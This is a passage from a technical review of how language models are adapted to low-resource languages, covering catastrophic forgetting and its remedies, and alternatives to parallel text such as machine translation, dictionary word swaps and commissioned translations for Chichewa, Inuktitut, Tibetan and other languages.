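However, Springer and colleagues did not test adaptation to new languages, and they found no overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had seen about 430 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 8B roughly 1,900, while overtraining appeared in OLMo-1B at around 2,500. If overtraining depends on tokens per parameter, which the paper doesn't establish, Llama 3 8B would be close to the threshold but not clearly past it.

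The English mathematics scores also fit the simpler explanation given earlier, that any model trained on the new mix moves towards the level that mix supports. The table gives the percentage of MGSM problems each model solved in English.

| Base model | Before CPT | After the monolingual mix | After the bilingual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | about 18 | 34.0 | not trained |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
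| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2 | 39.6 | 33.2 |

(Llama 2 had the team's earlier mix.)

The three models started nearly 40 points apart and finished between 33% and 40%, with a standard error of about 3 points on each score. The evidence on Belebele is more mixed. Llama 3 and 3.1 began 4.5 points apart and ended within a point of each other after the monolingual training, but Llama 2 stayed near chance. Both mechanisms could be at work. Fragility would be a reason to make smaller changes to the parameters, and the pull of the training mix would be a reason to include better English, mathematics and code in it.

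### Remedies and their price

An effective remedy for forgetting keeps S_high from falling, so it leaves the gap G larger than it would otherwise have been. If G were the only measure, the remedy would appear to make things worse.

Replay is the remedy with the most support. The most dramatic example is *MEUSLI* (2026), which describes a component that connects speech to a language model in 28 languages. Further training on Ukrainian alone raised its word error rate from 4.09% to 90.34% in Spanish and from 8.68% to 100.6% in Polish. (The rate counts extra words as errors, so it can exceed 100%.) The model was producing Ukrainian regardless of the language spoken. Mixing in 1,000 samples from each old language returned their error rates almost to the original levels, with an error rate of 17.56% in Ukrainian. A small component is easier to overwrite and repair than a whole language model.

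For language models, Nguyen and colleagues rely on Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), who found that even 5% replay helps considerably and recommended 25%, which takes a quarter of the training budget away from the new languages. The right share probably depends on how much new text there is, and a team can search for it with little compute. Ji and colleagues judged a search for the best mix infeasible, but Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sailor*, the forerunner of Sailor 2, tuned their mixture on small proxy models before training the larger ones.

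Springer and colleagues found that a lower learning rate preserves more of what the base model knew, but it also limits what the model can learn from the new text. Nguyen and colleagues used a rate of 0.0002, twice that of Ji and colleagues, for a much shorter run. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) used much lower peak rates of 0.00003 over 150 billion tokens for its 30-billion-parameter model and 0.00001 over 33.5 billion tokens for its 120-billion-parameter model. The team also skipped the usual final decay of the rate so that the model would stay easier to change during instruction tuning. The training text emphasizes question answering, mathematics, code and science, and includes parallel text in both directions.

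After post-training, the smaller model's score on a set of Southeast Asian tests rose from 46.06 to 51.57, and the larger model's rose from 49.30 to 63.44. These scores reflect the whole pipeline and cover Southeast Asian languages, so they can't show how much the low rate helped English. The team kept the original tokenizer, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as their previous one, and they suspect that adding more data in such languages brings diminishing returns.

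Model merging needs no further training at all. It averages the parameters of the base model and the further-trained one:

θ_merged = α × θ_before + (1 − α) × θ_after

Merging a fine-tuned model with its base at α = 0.5 moves each parameter halfway back, so one that went from 0.30 to 0.50 returns to 0.40. According to *Model Merging* (2026), practitioners commonly use merging to recover general skills after aggressive fine-tuning, for instance in models specialised for animal sounds or robotics. If scores moved in proportion to the parameters, merging the bilingual Llama 3 halfway with its base would recover 8.9 points in English on Belebele and lose 3.0 in Northern Sotho. The gap between the two languages would widen from 21.6 points to 33.4.

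Scores may not follow such a neat pattern. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), merging the base version of Qwen 2.5 with its programming version caused moderate forgetting compared with the programming model and recovered little. The researchers suspect that the two models' parameters had drifted further apart than is usual in work on merging. A model that has had 671 billion tokens of CPT may also have drifted a long way. Llama 3 and Ji's models are public, so anyone could check how scores change by merging them at several values of α and running Belebele on the results.

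The SEA-LION v3.5 models combine merging with generous replay. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the developers used 200 billion tokens, including 50 billion of English and 40 billion of code, and merged models between training stages.

Sailor 2's developers took another route and added capacity, enlarging Qwen 2.5 from 7 to 8 billion parameters and from 14 to 20 billion with an approach similar to LLaMA Pro. In LLaMA Pro, the added layers start out passing their input through unchanged, and only they are trained, which preserves the knowledge in the original layers. The larger model takes more compute to run. Sailor 2's 500 billion tokens of training data also included 100 billion tokens of English, so its results can't separate the effect of the extra layers from that of replay.

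SeaLLM 3 goes furthest in protecting the old parameters. Its developers update only the neurons that seem to serve a particular language. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) gives one way to find such neurons. Record how often a neuron is active on text in each language, scale those rates so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ q(language) × ln q(language)

A neuron that is active on 60% of Thai tokens and 1% of tokens in each of three other languages has an entropy of 0.24 across the four languages, compared with 1.39 for a neuron equally active in all of them. Low-entropy neurons were few and mostly in the first and last layers, and switching them on or off could change the language in which a model replied. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) found that in two mostly English models, English neurons overlap little with those of other languages.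 If that holds, training the Lao neurons should have little effect on English. SeaLLM 3's developers trained the neurons for one language at a time and then merged the results.

The scores that Nguyen and colleagues collected are consistent with a real trade-off. On XCOPA, SeaLLM 3 has the best Chinese score of the five models they compare (77.0%) and ties for the best English score (87.8%). It is also the worst of the five at translating from English, with BLEU scores of 0.91 into Lao and 3.16 into Khmer. Its training method may explain only part of these results, because it started from Qwen 2, which was already strong in Chinese, and its developers have not published how much text they used. All five models score between 85% and 88% on XCOPA in English, so the remedies differ little on that test.

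Limiting which parameters can change does not guarantee that a model keeps its earlier language skills. *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that LoRA, a common method that restricts updates to a small set of directions, only partly prevents forgetting, because a new language may need larger changes than such updates can make without disturbing the old ones. Ji's tables allow a rough check on the story test. MaLA-500, which had only low-rank updates to Llama 2, lost 3.5 points in English and 1.8 in Burmese. EMMA-500, which changed all of Llama 2's parameters, lost 0.6 in English and gained 9.9 in Burmese. The restricted model did worse in both languages, though the two also differed in their training text.

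### Whether the trade is worth making

Ji and colleagues call the losses in strong languages "arguably acceptable" because their aim was to adapt the models to low-resource languages. There is a fair case for this, since someone who needs help in English can use another model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one trained on 500 languages. The case is stronger for translation, because these models translate better than their base models in every group of languages, French and German included.

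For anything broader than translation, the case for the adapted model looks weak. Many Northern Sotho speakers also read and write English, sometimes in the same message, and their school and work documents are often in English. They would get far better answers from the original Llama 3 in English, which scores 74.56% on Belebele, than from the adapted model in Northern Sotho, which scores 35.22%. Only people who cannot use English at all benefit, and they gain six points on a test where guessing scores 25%.

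Questions about mathematics and code are harder to route to a second model because they can come in any language. Swahili speakers got a model that was better at mathematics, while Thai speakers got a worse one. Both training mixes contained a good deal of code, but none of the 12 tests measures programming, so it is unknown whether the models kept that skill.

The objection is also technical, because losses in English could eventually harm the speakers whom the training was meant to help. Much of the hope for parallel text is that it connects a weak language to what the model learned in English, and if training erodes that knowledge, the weak language has less to draw on. The falls in mathematics and reading make this a reasonable worry, although the gains in Burmese and Swahili on the story test suggest that the damage had not yet outweighed the benefit there.

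## Languages with almost no parallel text

Some languages have almost no sentence pairs to train on. When Lu and colleagues gathered text for the 102 languages of LLaMAX, they found 4.3 million pairs involving French but only 91 for Dholuo, 54 for Umbundu and 8 for Kamba. They found none for Kabuverdianu, and they had no monolingual text in any of these four languages. Researchers have tried several substitutes for parallel text, but most of the successes come from languages that had more pairs to begin with than the label "low-resource" suggests.

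### Translating English text by machine

The most direct substitute is to machine-translate good English text into the target language. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues did this at Microsoft in *BYOL* (2026) for Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, and Māori, spoken in New Zealand. They call a language low-resource if FineWeb2 contains between 5 million and 2 billion words of it.

To choose a translator, they first tested systems by translating 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back. Microsoft's Azure Translator scored 44.9 BLEU, Google Translate 42.4 and GPT-4o 34.0. They then used Azure to translate part of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational English web pages. The final training mix has equal parts of Chichewa web text, English text and translated Chichewa, 433 million tokens in all (745 million for Māori). The web text is also partly machine-written, because GPT-5 rewrote it to correct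 errors and expand on its content.

To see what each component of the training data adds, the team continued training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on four different mixes, for Chichewa only. Professional translators produced the test material for four of the 13 Chichewa scores (an exam in many subjects, Belebele, and Flores-200 in both directions), and Azure translated the material for the other nine. The table averages the two groups separately.

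| Training text | Human-translated tests | Azure-translated tests | All Chichewa tests | English tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemma 3 4B) | 38.14 | 40.75 | 39.95 | 65.17 |
| Chichewa web text | 47.52 | 49.33 | 48.77 | 64.58 |
| The same text, rewritten | 47.25 | 50.41 | 49.44 | 65.24 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and English | 47.65 | 50.47 | 49.60 | 65.37 |
| Rewritten Chichewa, English and translated Chichewa | 49.33 | 52.93 | 51.82 | 65.29 |

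Ordinary Chichewa web text produced three quarters of the total gain. The translated text added 2.2 points, but it also doubled the amount of Chichewa in the mix, so some of that gain may come simply from having more Chichewa text.

The tests also favour the method because Azure generated both the extra training text and nine of the tests. A model could therefore score higher by learning Azure's Chichewa. The translated text raised scores by 2.5 points on Azure's tests and by 1.7 on the human-translated ones, so there still seems to be a real but smaller gain. Rewriting the web text raised scores only on Azure's tests.

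On Belebele, the final mix raised Chichewa accuracy from 38.22% to 45.44% and lowered English only slightly, from 79.22% to 77.33%, so about four fifths of the narrowing of the gap came from Chichewa improving. In Ji and colleagues' model, three quarters of the narrowing between English and Northern Sotho came from English getting worse. Zamir's team used a fifth of Ji's learning rate and trained on about 1.7 billion tokens, compared with Ji's hundreds of billions.

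They also merged models after instruction tuning. With B for the base Gemma 3, T for Google's instruction-tuned version and E for their own Chichewa model, the merged parameters are

M = B + 0.4 × (T − B) + 0.6 × (E − B)

The merged model scored 50.9 on the Chichewa tests, against 50.5 for E alone. It solved 57.6% of the English school mathematics problems, compared with 38.8% for E and 47.2% for Google's model. So a merged model can outperform both its parents, and scores need not change in proportion to the parameters. But the team picked the weights 0.4 and 0.6 using the same tests, which inflates the result somewhat.

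This route is circular because a translator learns from parallel text. A good English-to-Chichewa translator exists only because Chichewa already has translation pairs. Lu and colleagues collected 3.1 million of them, and 3.4 million for Māori. For a language with a few thousand pairs, the translator is poor or missing, and a model trained on a poor one's output would learn its mistakes as correct usage. Zamir and colleagues did not try the method with a bad translator, so their results don't show how good the translator has to be. They judge direct training infeasible for languages with under 5 million words.

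### Swapping words with a dictionary

Dictionaries exist for many languages that have no translated sentences. Alastruey and colleagues count 1,012 languages with at least 1,000 entries in the PanLex dictionaries.

In 2024 Lu and colleagues used PanLex and a smaller collection, MUSE, to create artificial sentence pairs for training. They merged the bilingual dictionaries so that each word was linked to its translations in several languages, then replaced random words in a sentence with their translations. "The boat left at dawn" might become "The mashua left at alfajiri". They paired the mixed sentence with the original's existing translation if the original came from parallel text, and with the original itself if it came from monolingual text.

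The team tested both versions on Llama 2, using 12,500 sentence pairs for each translation direction among six languages, plus monolingual text. The table averages the eight spBLEU scores they report, for translation into and out of English, Tamil, Thai and Chinese.

| Training text | Average spBLEU |
|---|---|
| Parallel and monolingual text, unchanged | 10.48 |
| Words swapped in half of the parallel text | 10.76 |
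| Words swapped in the monolingual text | 10.22 |

Swapping words helped slightly when real parallel text was available and hurt slightly when it was not, so it can supplement parallel text but is a poor replacement for it. A bigger dictionary usually helped. English-to-Chinese translation scored 16.64 with PanLex's 1.3 million Chinese entries and 14.65 with MUSE's 139,000. The smallest dictionary in that comparison had about 21,600 entries, so the experiment did not test whether the method works for a language with only 1,000.

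The full LLaMAX run used dictionaries and a translation model to add data for language pairs with fewer than 25,000 sentence pairs. It used 64 billion tokens and took more than 60 days on 24 A100 GPUs, or about 35,000 GPU hours.

### Training on monolingual text alone

If a language has some text but no translations, continual pre-training can only use that text as it is. The best evidence for this approach is the first of Zamir's four mixes, which contained only Chichewa web text. It raised the chrF++ score for English-to-Chichewa translation from 23.22 to 45.11, and all the later additions together raised it only to 48.66. The rewritten version of that web text has about 144 million tokens. But Google pre-trained Gemma 3 on some parallel text, so the base model may already have been able to connect Chichewa with English.

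Nag and colleagues worked with far less, at most 30,000 sentences in each of nine Indian languages. To choose the sentences, they gave each one a score:

score(sentence) = Σ over its words of [α × popularity(word) + β × importance(word)]

A word is popular if its tokens also occur in many other words. It is important if it often appears near other important words, as measured by PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. The study trained Llama 3 8B on the highest-ranked sentences and, for comparison, on the lowest-ranked ones, using LoRA to save computation. The scores are chrF++ for translation from English, using the best of three training sizes.

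| Language | Before | Highest-ranked sentences | Lowest-ranked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 31.01 | 31.51 | 24.21 |
| Punjabi | 27.23 | 27.91 | 18.97 |
| Sanskrit | 12.35 | 15.15 | 16.21 |
| Konkani | 1.86 | 18.81 | 0.71 |
| Bodo | 0.89 | 20.31 | 17.12 |
| Santali | 0.63 | 12.24 | 16.51 |

Training on the highest-ranked sentences gave better results than training on the lowest-ranked ones in seven of the nine languages. In Santali, the weakest language before training, the lowest-ranked sentences gave the better result. The comparison is flawed because the score adds up over the words in a sentence, so long sentences rank higher than short ones. The highest-ranked 30,000 sentences therefore probably contain much more text than the lowest-ranked 30,000. A random sample with the same number of words would have been a better control.

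These gains came with losses in English. Scores on a question-answering test with English answers fell in six of the nine languages. In runs with an enlarged vocabulary, adding 20,000 English sentences to the training data raised the scores in four languages, lowered them in three and left two unchanged, so this small amount of replay was not a reliable remedy.

A small training run on Tibetan achieved little. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 200,000 Tibetan texts using eight H20 graphics processors. They then trained it on 50,000 instructions with responses, four fifths of which were Tibetan tasks, including translation from Chinese and English.

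| Measure | Before | After Tibetan text | After instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Tibetan text | 2.98 | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| Chinese to Tibetan, chrF | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| English to Tibetan, chrF | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

Perplexity nearly halved, so the model got much better at predicting Tibetan tokens, but its translations still had almost nothing in common with the references. Chen and colleagues correctly describe the chrF gain as threefold, but a score of 6.6 out of 100 is far too low for the translations to be useful. The second stage also contained translation pairs, so only the middle column shows the effect of monolingual text alone.

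### Models built only for translation

Alastruey and colleagues at Meta built models specifically for translation instead of teaching a general model a new language. Their models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and all of them match or beat a general model with 70 billion parameters at translation. A small model needs much less computing power to run, which matters to users in places where little is available.

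The models translate from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with what the team calls non-trivial quality, which is a low bar. The number of languages they understand "sufficiently well" rose from about 200 to over 400. For most of the 1,600, the test consists of Bible verses. The proposed test set is the Gospel of John, because it differs most from the other Gospels. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models translate news or conversation in these languages.

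General models could often understand a poorly supported language but not write it. When they translated Bible verses from English into 1,560 languages, many produced text that barely resembled the target language. The specialised models wrote coherent text in many more languages. This pattern fits Nag's earlier results for Konkani.

Since pairs are so scarce, the team also uses text without translations. One method is back-translation, in which the model translates a human-written sentence in, say, Wolof into English, and the two form a training pair with English as the source. The model therefore learns to write Wolof from human text, and the translation mistakes are in the English it reads. In BYOL's translated web pages, the mistakes are instead in the text that the model learns to imitate. Back-translation supplied about 135 million sentences in more than 2,000 languages, whereas mining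 supplied only about 100,000 in 60.

Another method uses a sentence encoder like those used for mining. Alastruey and colleagues attached such an encoder to a decoder, a network that writes text, and found a way to train the combination on non-parallel text. Aligned embeddings make this possible in principle. The decoder can learn to turn the embedding of a Wolof sentence back into that sentence. If an English sentence with the same meaning has nearly the same embedding, the decoder should then be able to write the Wolof translation without having trained on that pair. This version can write in about 250 languages, far fewer than the other version.

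The team can also help a finished model by giving it retrieved examples. A program searches a store of existing translations for sentences similar to the one being translated and puts them in the prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so a community with a few hundred medical translations could use them immediately. Alastruey and colleagues report that retrieval further improves translation quality for languages with suitable data.

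Results for Inuktitut give some idea of how much examples in a prompt can help. Zamir and colleagues class the language as extreme-low-resource because it has under 5 million words in FineWeb2. They trained two small translation networks for it, one for each direction. The table shows BLEU averaged over four test sets from parliament, news and children's books.

| System | Inuktitut to English | English to Inuktitut |
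|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 12.00 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5, five examples | 14.80 | 5.55 |
| Azure Translator | 29.16 | 11.94 |
| The team's networks | 32.80 | 16.25 |

Five examples raised GPT-5's scores by two or three points, but it still scored far below both dedicated translators. Scores for translation into Inuktitut are low partly because of its long words, as with Finnish.

The small networks can also translate for a larger model. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 lost over 50% in accuracy when they answered exam questions in Inuktitut instead of English. Translating the questions into English first recovered between 11.5% and 14.6%, so most of the loss remained. The exam was multiple choice, so the system did not have to write answers in Inuktitut, which is the harder step.

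Inuktitut has little web text but plenty of parallel text. Its machine translation systems trained on 1.3 million sentence pairs from the debates of Nunavut's parliament, which would make it high-resource under the rule in *No Language Left Behind*. This approach would not work for a language without such an archive. However, Alastruey and colleagues found that models translate some languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs surprisingly well, apparently because those languages closely resemble a high-resource one.

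### Collecting new translations with speakers

The remaining option is to pay people to translate. Alastruey's team commissioned MeDLEy, a set of translations covering 108 languages that each had between 1,000 and 40,000 translated pairs beforehand. Translators were hard to find, only partly because the populations are small. In many communities, older speakers know the language best but have a national language such as Spanish as their second, while younger speakers know English but are less fluent in the community's language. The team therefore lets translators work from languages other than English, such as Spanish for K'iche' and Mískito. It also gives them whole paragraphs and notes on who is speaking and how formally, because the English "you" doesn't show whether the speaker is addressing a man, a woman or a crowd.

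Human translation costs too much to supply the amounts of parallel text that pre-training uses. Assuming 15 words per sentence and a fee of 20 US cents per word, 40,000 pairs, one of the points at which Alastruey's team saw translation quality change, would cost roughly $120,000 for one language. The next such point, 1 million pairs, would cost roughly $3 million. Human translation is affordable for tests, fine-tuning and seeding back-translation.

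Parallel text costs less to collect in Nunavut because the government already publishes in both English and Inuktitut. It gave Zamir and colleagues bilingual news articles and children's books. GPT-5 matched up the sentences, yielding 29,632 pairs for training and 1,556 for testing. Speakers also translated the exam questions into Inuktitut. The new pairs make up only about 2% of the human-translated training data, so their quantity alone can't explain much of the translation models' lead over Azure, though they do cover subjects that parliament rarely discusses.

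The arrangement also affects who controls the data. A public institution in Nunavut supplied the material, and outsiders can use only part of it, because the team has published the translated exam but labels the news and book collections as internal. That is more control than speakers have over the web pages and Bible translations in most training collections, but a government's agreement is not the same as the consent of the writers and translators whose sentences a model learns from. Chen and colleagues write that work on Tibetan should involve Tibetan communities and respect their cultural ownership, but their own training text came from existing datasets. Zamir's team also calls for community-driven collection with strong data governance.

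### Which languages the evidence covers

The table lists the languages in which each route produced a measured gain and the most important case that the experiments leave open.

| Route | Languages with a measured gain | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated English (Zamir and colleagues) | Chichewa; Māori with the full recipe only | Languages with a poor translator |
| Dictionary swaps (Lu and colleagues) | Small average gains in tests centred on English, Tamil, Thai and Chinese | Dictionaries of a few thousand entries |
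| Monolingual text (Zamir and colleagues, Nag and colleagues, Chen and colleagues) | Chichewa, Assamese, Konkani, Bodo, Santali; Tibetan from a very low start | Whether the output is good enough to use |
| Translation models (Alastruey and colleagues, Zamir and colleagues) | Bible verses in about 1,600 languages; Inuktitut | Everyday text in most of the 1,600 |
| New bilingual data (Zamir and colleagues) | Inuktitut, combined with parliamentary debates | The effect of the new pairs by themselves |

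For Umbundu or Kamba, the table lists little beyond translation models trained largely on the Bible. Every route also relies on people writing the language. Zamir and colleagues point out that many of the languages with the least text are mainly spoken, so their speakers may need a system that can process and produce speech before better written translation is of much use to them.
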